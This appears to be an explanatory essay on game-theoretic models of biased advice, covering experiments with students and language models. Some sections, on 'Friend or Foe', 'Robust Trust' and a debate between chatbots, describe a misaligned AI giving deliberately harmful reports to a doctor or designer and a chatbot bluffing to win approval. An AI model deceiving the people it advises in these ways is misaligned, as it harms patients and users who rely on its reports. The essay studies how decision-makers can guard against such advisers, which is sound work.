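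Suppose he keeps her only if he thinks she is at least as likely to be competent as a randomly chosen replacement. She is certain to keep her job if she gives the simple advice, but has only a 60 percent chance if she gives the conditional advice. By Davies's formula, she gives the conditional advice, which is better, only if the job is worth at most a quarter of what she gains from one correct decision.

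Simple advice can therefore prevent everyone, including the doctor, from finding out that she is ignorant. In an extension where she knows whether she is competent, incompetent doctors copy whatever competent ones do, so the patient learns nothing from the kind of advice he gets.

Davies points out that the patient could get the better advice by making his adviser's job secure, or by making clear that he won't consult her again. In either case, she no longer loses anything by being wrong.

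A rule that allows only endorsements forces advisers to keep their advice simple. If the doctor would have given the conditional advice, the patient loses ten percentage points of accuracy and a chance to learn whether she is any good. The rule makes no difference to the patient if concern for her reputation would have led her to keep it simple anyway, which may be common. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) cites Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 result that advisers concerned with their reputations typically can't be fully truthful, so they communicate only coarsely.

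It also matters that the simple advice in Davies's model is always "have the treatment". A doctor who said yes to some patients and no to others would build up a record that people could check.

### When is a claim about confidence credible?

Letting the adviser say how sure she is doesn't help if she will always claim to be certain. The engineer could be somewhat truthful about her confidence because she too would lose from a bad project. An adviser who cares only about looking competent doesn't have that reason to be truthful.

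Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, ask when an adviser would admit that she doesn't know the answer. In their model, a competent adviser learns the answer if the question is answerable, while an incompetent one learns nothing. Suppose half of all advisers are competent, 40 percent of questions are answerable, and yes and no are equally likely to be right.

If every adviser were honest, all the incompetent advisers would say "I don't know", and so would competent ones facing unanswerable questions. A client who heard this answer would put the probability that the adviser was competent at 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. If an adviser guessed instead and turned out to be right, the client would be certain that the adviser was competent.

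The client would have little reason to carry out a threat to think badly of anyone who guesses wrong, because a competent adviser facing an unanswerable question knows no more about the answer than an incompetent one and has just as much reason to guess. Backus and Little therefore assume that a wrong guess shows only that the adviser didn't know, which leaves the client's estimate at 37.5 percent. Guessing can't hurt the adviser and might help, so she guesses instead of admitting that she doesn't know. When advisers care only about their reputations, checking whether they turn out to be right is never enough on its own to make them all admit uncertainty.

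Now suppose the client later learns both the right answer and whether the question was answerable. If a competent adviser says "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, the client still thinks she is as likely as not to be competent. If she guesses instead, he can conclude that she was bluffing and judge her incompetent.

An incompetent adviser can't tell which questions are answerable. If she says "I don't know", there is a 60 percent chance that the question was unanswerable, in which case the client thinks she is 50 percent likely to be competent. Otherwise he knows she is incompetent, so his estimate averages 30 percent. If she guesses, he concludes that she is incompetent unless the question was answerable and she got it right, which happens one time in five, so his estimate averages at most 20 percent. Admitting ignorance is better for her too, so the client can believe both her answers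 and her admissions.

The client needs someone who can judge the question, not just the answer. Backus and Little suggest peer review, or having experts manage other experts. In their model, an adviser who cares a little about the decision will sometimes admit uncertainty if someone checks the question, even if no one checks the answer.

An adviser who can only say "approve" or "reject" can't admit that she doesn't know. She has to guess, and voters can't tell her guess from a considered opinion. Adding an "I don't know" option would solve this, but it would also give a manipulative adviser a third message to choose from. Whether to allow it therefore depends on which kind of adviser the designer expects.

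Letting the adviser say more is thus a remedy for only some of these problems.

| Endorsements do harm when | Would saying more help? |
|---|---|
| Those who write the proposals need votes and can foresee an endorsement that voters will follow | Yes, if she speaks before they write the proposals and her bias is moderate |
| Voters know more together than the adviser does, but follow her anyway | Not by itself, since the members in the Edinburgh experiment already knew how accurate the public signal was |
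| The decision depends on how sure she is or on conditions she leaves out | Yes, if she shares enough of the decision-maker's interests or someone can check whether the question was answerable |

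## What other safeguards are there besides restricting the message?

A designer can change the setting in which the adviser speaks without restricting what she says. He can bring in a rival adviser, split the question into parts, let the adviser decide within limits, or add a go-between. He can also limit what the adviser knows or how far the decision-maker responds to her. Economists worked out most of these safeguards for a single decision-maker, so it isn't obvious that they also protect a group of voters.

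### Competing advisers

Suppose two engineers both know the best plant size, s, and both want a larger plant. The manager asks them separately and builds the smaller of the two sizes they report. If one engineer tells the truth, the other gains nothing by overstating, because the manager will use the lower figure, and understating would lead to a plant smaller than s. Both therefore report s, however large their biases are. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that two fully informed advisers can always reveal everything when their biases point in the same direction.

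This works only if neither engineer hears the other first. If both have a bias of 0.08 and the best size is 0.40, each would like 0.48, so if the first reports 0.45, the second has no reason to correct her. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study advisers who speak in turn and find that no equilibrium reveals everything. In their model, consulting a second adviser with a bias in the same direction never helps, but consulting one with the opposite bias always does.

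Suppose instead that the manager separately asks two engineers with opposite biases. The first wants s + 0.08 and reports 0.50, while the second wants s − 0.08 and reports 0.40. If the best size is 0.40, the first has overstated it and prefers anything between 0.40 and 0.56 to the truth. If it is 0.50, the second has understated it and prefers anything between 0.34 and 0.50. To deter both lies, the manager has to respond to these reports by building 0.34 or less, or 0.56 or more. If the engineers expect this, both tell the truth and he never has to do it. By Ambrus and Takahashi's condition, such a deterrent exists for every pair of reports as long as neither bias exceeds 1/4.

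But the response is strange, since neither engineer suggested anything close to 0.34 or 0.56. Two honest engineers who made small measurement errors would constantly contradict each other, and he would keep building plants of the wrong size.

When a decision involves several issues, the decision-maker can often get honest advice by asking each adviser only about matters on which that adviser's interests match the decision-maker's. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that several advisers can then generally reveal all their information, however large the conflict of interest.

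Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate the idea with a budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. The policymaker lets the right-wing analyst's report determine education spending and the left-wing analyst's report determine military spending. Neither analyst can then use her report to raise spending on the item she favours.

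The two analysts' reports can still conflict if they add up to more than the budget, as when the right-wing analyst recommends 60 percent for education and the left-wing analyst recommends 50 percent for the military. The policymaker can deter this by threatening to spend everything on healthcare, the worst outcome for both. If the budget covered only education and the military, no outcome would be bad for both, and two strongly biased analysts could not reveal everything.

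Full revelation is still possible in some cases where the decision-maker doesn't know the direction or size of the advisers' biases. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) analyses this problem. All these results, however, assume that every adviser knows the state exactly.

When each adviser has only part of the information, adding a second adviser can make the first less honest. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) consider a leader who has some evidence of her own and can consult a well-informed adviser, a more loyal but less informed one, or both. The best policy is again a number between 0 and 1. Each piece of evidence is a "high" or "low" reading, and the larger the number, the more likely a "high" reading is.

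If the leader consults only the well-informed adviser, changing his report from "low" to "high" raises her decision by 1/4. A lie would overshoot what he wants unless his bias is above 1/8. If she also consults someone else, each report moves her decision less, so a smaller bias can make lying worthwhile.

Suppose the loyal adviser misreads his evidence one time in ten. If the leader relies on both advisers, the informed one lies when his bias is above about 0.11, according to the formula of Migrow and colleagues. With a bias of 0.12, he therefore lies if she relies on both but is honest if she consults him alone. Her expected loss is 0.042 with the informed adviser alone and 0.047 if she can believe only the loyal one. She should therefore dismiss the loyal adviser, even though his interests are closer to hers.

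### Many advisers, or a second listener

Adding many more advisers doesn't necessarily help either. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Chen (2025) considers shareholders who cast advisory votes on an acquisition before a manager decides whether to accept it. Each shareholder has only weak evidence about the acquisition. Everyone wants it if it is very profitable, and nobody wants it if it is a disaster. In between, the shareholders oppose it, but the manager wants it because she likes running a bigger company.

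Suppose honest shareholders would approve 30 percent of the time in the bad state, 50 percent in the middle state and 70 percent in the good state. The manager wants to go ahead in the middle and good states, so with very many shareholders she would require about 40 percent approval. A single vote matters only if approval is close to 40 percent, which almost never happens in the good state. A shareholder whose vote matters can therefore infer that the acquisition is middling or bad. He wants to reject it in both cases, so he votes no regardless of his evidence instead of voting honestly.

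The problem remains even if the middle state is very unlikely, because with enough shareholders the good state is even less likely than the middle one when a single vote decides the outcome. Chen shows that when the parties differ moderately in how they weigh gains against losses, an arbitrarily small chance of such a state can destroy communication that would otherwise be almost fully honest. The manager can still get the outcome she wants if she can commit to choosing at random between two approval thresholds. Without commitment, she can't fully learn the state, however many shareholders she consults.

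Adding a second decision-maker can help where adding a second adviser doesn't. Feddersen and Gradwohl describe a committee whose members each have some evidence about solar power and want a plant built if its chance of success is at least 50 percent. If the only listener is a city manager who requires 75 percent, a member's vote matters only when the others are already quite positive. In that case the member wants the plant whatever his own evidence shows, so he always votes yes and the manager learns nothing.

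Suppose a second city has a more optimistic manager, who needs only 25 percent. A vote may then also matter because the other votes are so negative that one more "no" would stop this manager from building. Good evidence makes a committee member think his vote is more likely to change the cautious manager's decision, so he wants to vote yes. Bad evidence makes him think it is more likely to change the optimistic manager's decision, so he wants to vote no. Full honesty can then be an equilibrium, provided that both managers see all the individual votes and the members don't vote one after another.

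### Competition in front of voters

Schnakenberg finds that competition between experts doesn't completely eliminate harmful persuasion of voters. The example of A, B and C suggests why. A rival who wants the proposal to fail can't refute the adviser's announcement of who will lose, because it is true. He would like to persuade one of the two winners that she is the loser, but he would try this no matter who the real loser was, so the voters ignore him and the proposal still passes every time.

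A rival is more useful when the adviser is withholding something. In Alonso and Câmara's example with one winner and two losers, the politician gets the proposal passed by naming only one of the losers. A rival who also knows the state can announce the winner. The two losers then vote no and the proposal fails, whichever of the three voters is the winner, so the rival has no reason to lie. Each voter gets 0 instead of losing 0.3.

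Advisers may also compete to seem knowledgeable, with no stake in the decision. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) consider a user who compares answers from two chatbots and must approve one. One chatbot has the information needed to answer, while the other can only produce something plausible. Both seek the user's approval. The right answer is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the user knows roughly where it is, so she can rule out some wrong answers.

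Suppose her idea is off by at most 0.3. An uninformed answer near the middle of the scale will seem possible to her 30 percent of the time, but an answer at either end only 15 percent of the time. If she chooses at random when both answers seem possible, the uninformed chatbot does better with moderate answers, so it will no longer spread its answers the way true ones are spread.

Hörner and Onuchic show that the user can prevent this by favouring the more extreme answer when both seem possible. Under one such rule, an answer at the end of the scale wins 90 percent of these cases, while an answer in the middle wins 45 percent. Every uninformed answer then has the same 13.5 percent chance of approval. The informed chatbot does best by telling the truth, and the user picks it 86.5 percent of the time. No other equilibrium or more elaborate form of debate would let her pick it more often.

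This result is encouraging, but it is about finding the informed adviser. It doesn't cover a chatbot whose objective favors a particular decision by the user. A user with no knowledge of her own would also have nothing to check the answers against.

### One issue at a time

Schnakenberg also considers having voters decide one dimension of a policy at a time. If a policy affects both spending and pollution, an adviser can win some voters by talking about money and others by talking about clean air. If they vote on spending alone, they may differ only in how much they want to spend. If so, the voters fall in a fixed order from easiest to hardest to persuade, which protects the middle voter.

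Schnakenberg finds that this remedy doesn't eliminate the harm either, possibly because a voter who is safe on one issue may lose on another.

Suppose three voters face three proposals, and each proposal has a different opponent, who loses 3 if it passes. If it passes, the other two voters each gain 1 if it is good and lose 3 if it is bad. Good and bad are equally likely, so without advice all three proposals fail. An adviser who shares the majority's preferences on each proposal truthfully says which ones are good, and those pass. On average, each voter gains 1/2 from each of the two proposals he might like and loses 3/2 from the one he opposes, a net loss of 1/2, even though the majority on each proposal followed good advice.

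Splitting a policy also gives the adviser more verdicts to combine into a code. Some policies can't be split, for example when the same plant brings both the cost and the clean power.

### Letting the adviser decide

A manager who doesn't trust the engineer's advice could let her choose the plant. She would build s + b, so his loss would be b² in every state. With b = 0.08, this is 0.0064, compared with 0.0263 when he asks for her advice and decides himself.

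In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein showed that delegation of this kind often beats advice. In the uniform-quadratic case, delegation is better whenever advice can convey any information, because with N ≥ 2 intervals the loss from their unequal lengths, b²(N² − 1)/3, is at least b², the loss from delegation. Delegation also beats having no information when b² is below 1/12, that is, when the bias is below about 0.29.

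The manager can do better still by limiting the engineer's choice, an approach that goes back to Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the 1970s and 1980s. The best limit here is a maximum size of 1 − b, or 0.92 when b = 0.08. The engineer builds the maximum whenever s is above 1 − 2b. In those states s averages 1 − b, so the manager would choose that size himself if he knew only that she had hit the limit. His expected loss falls to b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0057.

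Delegation requires the manager to commit to accepting the adviser's choice. Otherwise he would subtract her bias from whatever size she chose, and her choice would become cheap talk.

Delegation also does nothing for A, B and C, because an adviser who decides for them passes the proposal in every state, just as she does by persuading them. How well delegation serves a group depends on the adviser's interests.

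### A noisy go-between

If the manager must keep the final decision, a neutral mediator may help by passing on the engineer's reports imprecisely. Suppose b = 0.30, which is too large for any credible advice. The engineer privately tells the mediator whether the best size is above or below 0.2. If she says "below", the mediator tells the manager "small". If she says "above", he says "large" five times in eight and "small" otherwise.

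A manager who hears "large" knows that s is above 0.2, so he builds 0.6. If he hears "small", there is a 40 percent chance that s is below 0.2 and a 60 percent chance that the mediator has distorted the engineer's report, so he builds 0.4. At s = 0.2 the engineer wants 0.5, halfway between the two sizes. She therefore prefers 0.4 when s is lower and 0.6 when s is higher, so she has no reason to lie to the mediator. The manager's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0733.

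Without the noise, he would build a plant of only 0.1 on hearing "small", so she would rarely be willing to say it. The mediator makes "small" less damaging to her by sometimes saying it when the best size is large.

Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani (2009), in *Mediation, Arbitration and Negotiation*, found that the lowest loss any mediator can achieve for the manager in this model is b(1 − b)/3 for biases b up to 1/2, which gives 0.0700 in this example.

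| Bias b | Best direct advice | Best mediator | Full delegation | Delegation with a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0245 | 0.0064 | 0.0057 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

A mediator helps much less than delegation when the bias is small. He has to be impartial and keep the engineer's actual report secret, because the manager would act on it if he learned it. For a committee, a mediator who adds no noise and passes on only "approve" or "reject" may be more useful, which would enforce the endorsement rule.

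### Limiting what an AI adviser knows

So far, the manager has known the direction of his adviser's bias. A user of an AI system may not know whether it is trying to help. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how much information a designer should give an AI that may be either aligned with her or trying to harm her. The AI predicts which patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth -1, and not treating is worth 0.

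Suppose 40 percent of patients need the treatment. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. Now suppose she gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, but she doesn't know how the attribute relates to need. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and she averages 0.4 per patient.

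In the worst case, the AI claims that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. This matches the known total, since two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom actually need it, and averages −0.6. Checking the AI's claims against past data therefore limits which lies it can tell but doesn't rule out disastrous ones.

She can reduce the danger by letting the AI single out fewer patients. If only 25 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1 percent from the rest, the AI can cause at most 1 percent to be treated by mistake. But the possible gain shrinks just as much. So for groups like this, she should let the AI use everything if she gives the best case more than half the weight, and otherwise tell it nothing.

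This protection weakens when about half the patients need treatment. An AI that can distinguish 1 percent of them from the rest can then get her to treat either the 1 percent or the other 99 percent. Restricting the AI's information therefore protects best when the right decision is already fairly clear without that information.

### Limiting the reaction

A decision-maker can also limit how much the AI's messages influence her decision, without restricting its information or what it can say. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) analyse an adviser that reports its honest belief with a known probability and is otherwise misaligned and might say anything. The decision-maker looks for the rule for responding to messages that does best on average, assuming that a misaligned adviser always sends the most harmful message.

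They prove that every optimal rule amounts to a trust region. The decision-maker takes the adviser's stated belief at face value if it falls within a certain range. Otherwise, she acts as though the adviser had stated the closest belief in that range. In both cases, she then combines the result with her own evidence by Bayes' rule.

In one example, a doctor has to decide whether a patient needs further tests. An AI reads the X-ray and states the probability that the patient is sick. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The AI's belief and the doctor's belief are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The doctor considers a missed illness as bad as an unnecessary test.

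If the AI is aligned with probability 3/4, the trust region runs from 36 to 64 percent. Suppose the AI reports a 95 percent chance of illness and the doctor's own evidence indicates 30 percent. If she took the AI's figure at face value, the combined chance would be 89 percent, and she would order the tests. Under the optimal rule she treats the AI's figure as 64 percent, which lowers the combined chance to 43 percent, so she doesn't order them. The AI can't get a patient tested unless the doctor's own evidence puts the chance of illness at 36 percent or more.

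The edges of the region depend on who sends extreme reports. Honest reports below 36 percent make up 27 percent of all cases, and on average 18 percent of those patients are sick. A misaligned AI does the most damage by giving low figures for patients who are probably sick. This happens in another 12.5 percent of cases, and 75 percent of those patients are sick. Altogether, 36 percent of patients with these low reports are sick, so the doctor is right to read them all as 36 percent.

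The last column below shows how often she can count on being right, given the 3/4 chance that the AI is aligned. The figures follow from Dworczak and Smolin's assumptions.

| What the doctor does | Right if the AI is aligned | Right if it does its worst | Right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Takes every report at face value | 83.3% | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| Uses the trust region | 80.2% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
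| Hears only "probably sick" or "probably healthy" | 79.7% | 67.2% | 76.6% |

Taking the AI at face value is worse than ignoring it, even though it is honest three times out of four. The trust region avoids most of that damage but modestly reduces accuracy when the AI is honest.

In the last row, the AI can give only an endorsement and the doctor discounts it correctly, treating "probably sick" as a 62.5 percent chance of illness. This works almost as well as the trust region, because both prevent an extreme report from having an extreme effect. As the AI becomes more trustworthy, the trust region widens, reaching 24 to 76 percent when the AI is aligned nine times in ten, but the endorsement can't become more detailed. With a fully aligned AI, the doctor would be right 83.3 percent of the time with its actual figures and 81.3 percent with endorsements.

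A limit on the reaction is therefore easier to adjust than a limit on the message, but someone has to know how likely the AI is to be aligned. Dworczak and Smolin suggest writing the rule down in advance or building it into the software, so that extreme outputs are automatically replaced or sent for a second check. A limit on the message also requires this judgment, since the decision-maker still has to decide how much weight to give an endorsement.

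### When is such advice worth having?

When the state has only two possibilities, such as sick or healthy, advice is guaranteed to have value only if the adviser is aligned with probability above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, a misaligned adviser can cancel out the honest reports by always reporting the opposite of what an aligned adviser would.

More possibilities make this harder. Suppose an adviser knows which of three equally likely faults a machine has and is aligned with probability 0.4. If a misaligned adviser names each of the two wrong faults equally often, the named fault is the right one 40 percent of the time, and each of the others is right 30 percent of the time. The report is informative even though the adviser is probably misaligned. Dworczak and Smolin show that the threshold can be as low as one divided by the number of states.

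Someone who makes a yes-or-no decision with no evidence of her own should generally follow every recommendation or ignore them all. For the manager of the solar plant, a good site is worth 1, a bad one is worth −3, and the two are equally likely. If he follows an adviser who is aligned with probability α and otherwise recommends only bad sites, he averages α/2 − 3(1 − α)/2. This is positive only if α is above 3/4.

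The right way to treat an extreme claim depends on what the adviser wants. Hörner and Onuchic's user favours the more extreme of two plausible answers, because a chatbot bluffing for approval prefers safe ones. The doctor discounts extreme reports, because an AI that wanted to harm her would use them. A reviewer who didn't know which kind of adviser she faced couldn't safely apply either rule.

Limiting the reaction to a message could in principle protect voters too. Suppose A, B and C each refuse to believe that any named person is more than 45 percent likely to pay. After the message "A pays", B would think he had a 27.5 percent chance of paying and expect 1 − 4 × 0.275 = −0.1. He and C would both vote no, and the proposal would fail. But the message is true, and B and C would gain 1 each by believing it. They would therefore abandon their rule unless the group could hold them to it, whereas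 the doctor has good reason to follow hers even after she hears the AI's report.

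## Do people and language models advise as the theory predicts?

The theoretical models so far assume that advisers work out their best message and that listeners allow for the adviser's interests when interpreting it. Economists have tested this with students playing for small sums of money, and researchers have started to test it with language models. Both the students and the language models reveal more information than they would in equilibrium, though perhaps for different reasons.

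### People reveal too much and trust too much

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at the University of California, Los Angeles play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The figures below come from this working paper, which preceded the 2006 journal version. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the adviser, who sent a number to the decision-maker. To be vague, the adviser could have the computer pick her message at random from a set such as "5 or 7 or 9". The decision-maker then chose an action from 1 to 9. He earned most by matching the true number, while the adviser earned most if his action exceeded it by a fixed amount, her bias. No two students met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

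In the most informative equilibrium, an adviser with a bias of 0.5 reveals the number exactly. With a bias of 1.2, she reveals only whether the number is above 3, and with a bias of 2, only whether it is above 1. With a bias of 4, she reveals nothing. The table compares the correlations this implies with what the students did.

| Adviser's bias | Message and true number, predicted | Actual | Action and message, predicted | Actual |
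|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, advisers with a larger bias revealed less information. But at every bias except the smallest, advisers revealed more, and decision-makers relied on them more, than in equilibrium, although the extra reliance at a bias of 1.2 could be due to chance.

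With a bias of 4, the theory predicts that messages will be uninformative. When the message was "5", however, the true number averaged 3.25. By Cai and Wang's payoff formula, the best response was to choose 3, which earned about 80 points on average, while believing the message and choosing 5 earned about 70. Across all messages, decision-makers averaged 65.8 points. They would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring the messages and always choosing 5. Advice can't hurt a lone decision-maker on average if he responds to it sensibly, but these students lost points because they trusted it too much.

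With a bias of 2, messages were more informative than in equilibrium, but the decision-makers' actions tracked the true number less closely (a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.71 in equilibrium). This is probably because the students played differently from one another. Some advisers always told the truth, while others named the action they wanted. Some decision-makers believed whatever they heard, while others subtracted the bias. A decision-maker who subtracts the bias from a truthful message chooses an action that is too low, and one who believes an inflated message chooses one that is too high.

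Cai and Wang found no sign of learning over 31 rounds, but Minozzi and Woon (2016) found that behaviour changed with experience. They had two advisers with private biases send messages to the same decision-maker at the same time. The advisers consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. The design differed from Cai and Wang's in several ways, so it is hard to say whether competition between the advisers explains the different result.

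People transmit less information as interests diverge, but often more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Blume, Lai and Lim, among other work, for this well-established pattern.

### Honesty or limited reasoning?

Perhaps people dislike lying in itself. If so, an adviser with a small bias may tell the truth even though exaggerating would lead to a decision the adviser prefers.

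The other main explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. In Cai and Wang's game, an adviser with a bias of 4 who expects the decision-maker to believe her adds 4 to the true number, up to the maximum of 9. She says "5" for 1, "7" for 3 and "9" for anything higher, which still reveals a good deal. If she expects him to subtract 4, she adds 8, so she always says "9" and reveals nothing. Under this explanation, messages are informative only because some people stop reasoning before they reach that point.

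Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, compared these explanations in an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong. In one of their games, only the adviser knows whether a colour is blue or green, and the decision-maker chooses among three options. The safe option always pays both players 50. If the colour is blue, the blue option pays both 80. If the colour is green, the green option pays the decision-maker 80 and the adviser 10, while the blue option pays the decision-maker 10 and the adviser 30. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals nothing and the decision-maker takes the safe option.

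An adviser who expects the decision-maker to take her words literally has no reason to lie in this game. If the colour is blue, she says so and gets 80. If it is green, her best message is "the color is either Blue or Green", because he then plays safe and she gets 50. Both statements are true, and she makes them out of self-interest. But a decision-maker who thought one step further would realise that "either" means the colour is green.

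Lafky and colleagues put most of the students in teams of two and had teammates write to each other about what they expected the other side to do. The vast majority of truthful messages were the sender's best response to those expectations. In a separate task with no receiver, the students rolled two virtual dice and were asked to report the lower number, but earned more for higher reports. Honesty in this task barely predicted honesty in the games. Advisers behaved no differently when they knew a round would count towards the other side's pay, so generosity doesn't seem to explain the results.

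*Cheap Talk Games*, a replication in Taiwan, also points to limited reasoning. The same people played a game with five states and a simpler one with three, and they came closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. Simplifying a game makes it easier to think ahead, but it shouldn't make people less averse to lying.

An adviser who dislikes lying may stay honest as she gains experience, but one who is honest because she hasn't thought far enough ahead may stop being honest once she does.

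### The trouble with changing one's advice

An adviser who keeps repeating a recommendation may look biased, while one who changes it may look uninformed. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, tested how people react to each, with 262 participants at Waseda University in Japan. A virtual pot was either blue or red, and three of its five balls were the same colour as the pot. In each of ten or twenty rounds, the adviser drew three balls, putting each one back, and then advised a guesser to choose "blue" or "red". The pot stayed the same throughout, so an adviser could grow surer of its colour. In some groups, every adviser wanted the guess to be right. In others, each adviser had a 20 or 50 percent chance of being a partisan who earned money whenever the guesser chose a particular colour.

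If the guesser has no other information, he should always follow the advice, because it is at least slightly informative. Even when half the advisers are partisans, the first recommendation is right 57 percent of the time. But guessers who faced possible partisans followed the advice only about 75 percent of the time. They were less likely to follow it when it had just changed or when the adviser had repeated it many times. When guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased, they were still less likely to follow advice that had just changed, but repetition no longer had this effect.

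Some of this resistance to changes may have been sensible. The prediction of full compliance assumes that advisers use everything they have seen, but 89.5 percent of the unbiased human advisers' recommendations matched the more common colour among the latest three balls. If an adviser following that rule says "red" four times and then "blue", the pot is still 86 percent likely to be red. Resistance to repetition is harder to defend, because even an adviser who looks only at her latest draws is more likely to keep saying "red" if the pot is red than if it is blue.

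Some guessers also drew one ball of their own each round. In theory, a ball that contradicts the first recommendation should outweigh it if half the advisers are partisans, but not if only a fifth are. This evidence helped guessers reject wrong advice and didn't make them less accurate overall.

Kamijo and colleagues also replaced the human adviser with a simple computer program and told guessers exactly how it worked, including that it made a mistake 10 percent of the time. People followed the program somewhat more often than they followed the human, and the researchers suggest that automated advice could help restore trust. But the difference was largest, about 15 percentage points, when the adviser was a partisan, which is when following the advice is least useful. Guessers still resisted changes in the program's advice when it might be biased. The program wasn't a language model, and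 few users of a language model know the rule behind its recommendations.

### Language models in the adviser's role

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the engineer's job in Crawford and Sobel's game. In each prompt, they told the model the true number between 0 and 1, its bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked it for one short message. They fixed the design in advance for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They logged 39,569 calls in total.

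To measure how much the messages revealed, they divided the scale into twenty equal bins and calculated what fraction of the uncertainty about the right bin a message removed. A score of 1 means the message identifies the bin, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages below leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4 percent of its answers.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Models' messages |
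|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, but always far more than the equilibrium allows. They mostly reported the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the numbers they gave were within 0.002 of that sum. Some of Cai and Wang's students did the same when they named the action they wanted. Neither those students nor the models added more to offset the correction a listener would make for the bias.

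The models revealed almost the same amount whether the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff or stressed accuracy and honesty. Even with the honesty prompts, nearly all the reports at a bias of 0.01 included the bias. These reports weren't necessarily lies, because most messages were bare numbers, and "0.48" could be either a false claim about the best size or a recommendation to build a plant of that size.

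### Could the models have been vaguer?

In another set of prompts, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The reasoning models then often stated one of the correct intervals. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 percent. The other four models almost never did.

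This doesn't show that the reasoning models can work out the equilibrium for themselves. The prompt told them to look for intervals, and the formula for the boundaries is probably in their training data. As a check, Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave the models a false hint, a number of intervals too high for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2 percent.

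The models also had no reason to be vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with a statistical program that learned from many examples what each model's messages meant. If a model always adds 0.08, the program learns to subtract 0.08 and recovers the true number. If the model instead reported only which of the three equilibrium intervals contained the number, the program would have to guess within that interval, and the model's loss would rise from 0.0064 to 0.0327. The hint increased the models' own losses in 29 of 32 comparisons. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment therefore doesn't show what models would do if being vague reduced their losses.

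### When the fault lies with the reader

The scoring program originally took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the true ones. This worked for bare numbers, but once the models started naming intervals, the program misread some messages by treating "Interval 7" as 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" as 0.51 on the same scale.

With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium intervals correctly to six decimal places in 80 percent of its messages. The original analysis gave the messages an information score of 0.17 and found only two intervals, the most it could find because of a separate error in its formula for counting them. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected both errors, the analysis found six intervals and gave a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium score of 0.53. They also checked the result without a fitted program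 by extracting the stated intervals from the text and comparing them with the correct ones.

The mistake would have made a model that described the equilibrium almost perfectly seem to have communicated hardly anything. The original analysis contained no sign of a problem. Any score for how much an adviser reveals also depends on how well the reader understands her, so researchers need to check the messages before concluding that an adviser is vague.

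### What a reader can do with "state plus bias"

Suppose the best plant size is 0.40 and a model with a bias of 0.08 reports 0.48. A manager who knows the bias subtracts 0.08 and builds a plant of size 0.40. His expected loss is zero, compared with 0.0263 in the most informative equilibrium.

A manager who doesn't know about the bias builds 0.48. He is off by 0.08 every time, as he would be if he let the adviser decide, but his loss is only about a quarter of the equilibrium loss. He is therefore better off wrongly trusting a naive adviser than he would be with a sophisticated adviser he fully understood.

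Correcting for an adviser's bias helps as long as the correction is less than twice the bias. If the manager subtracts 0.04 from the report, he halves his error from 0.08 to 0.04. If he subtracts 0.20, he builds 0.28 and is off by 0.12, which is worse than taking the report at face value.

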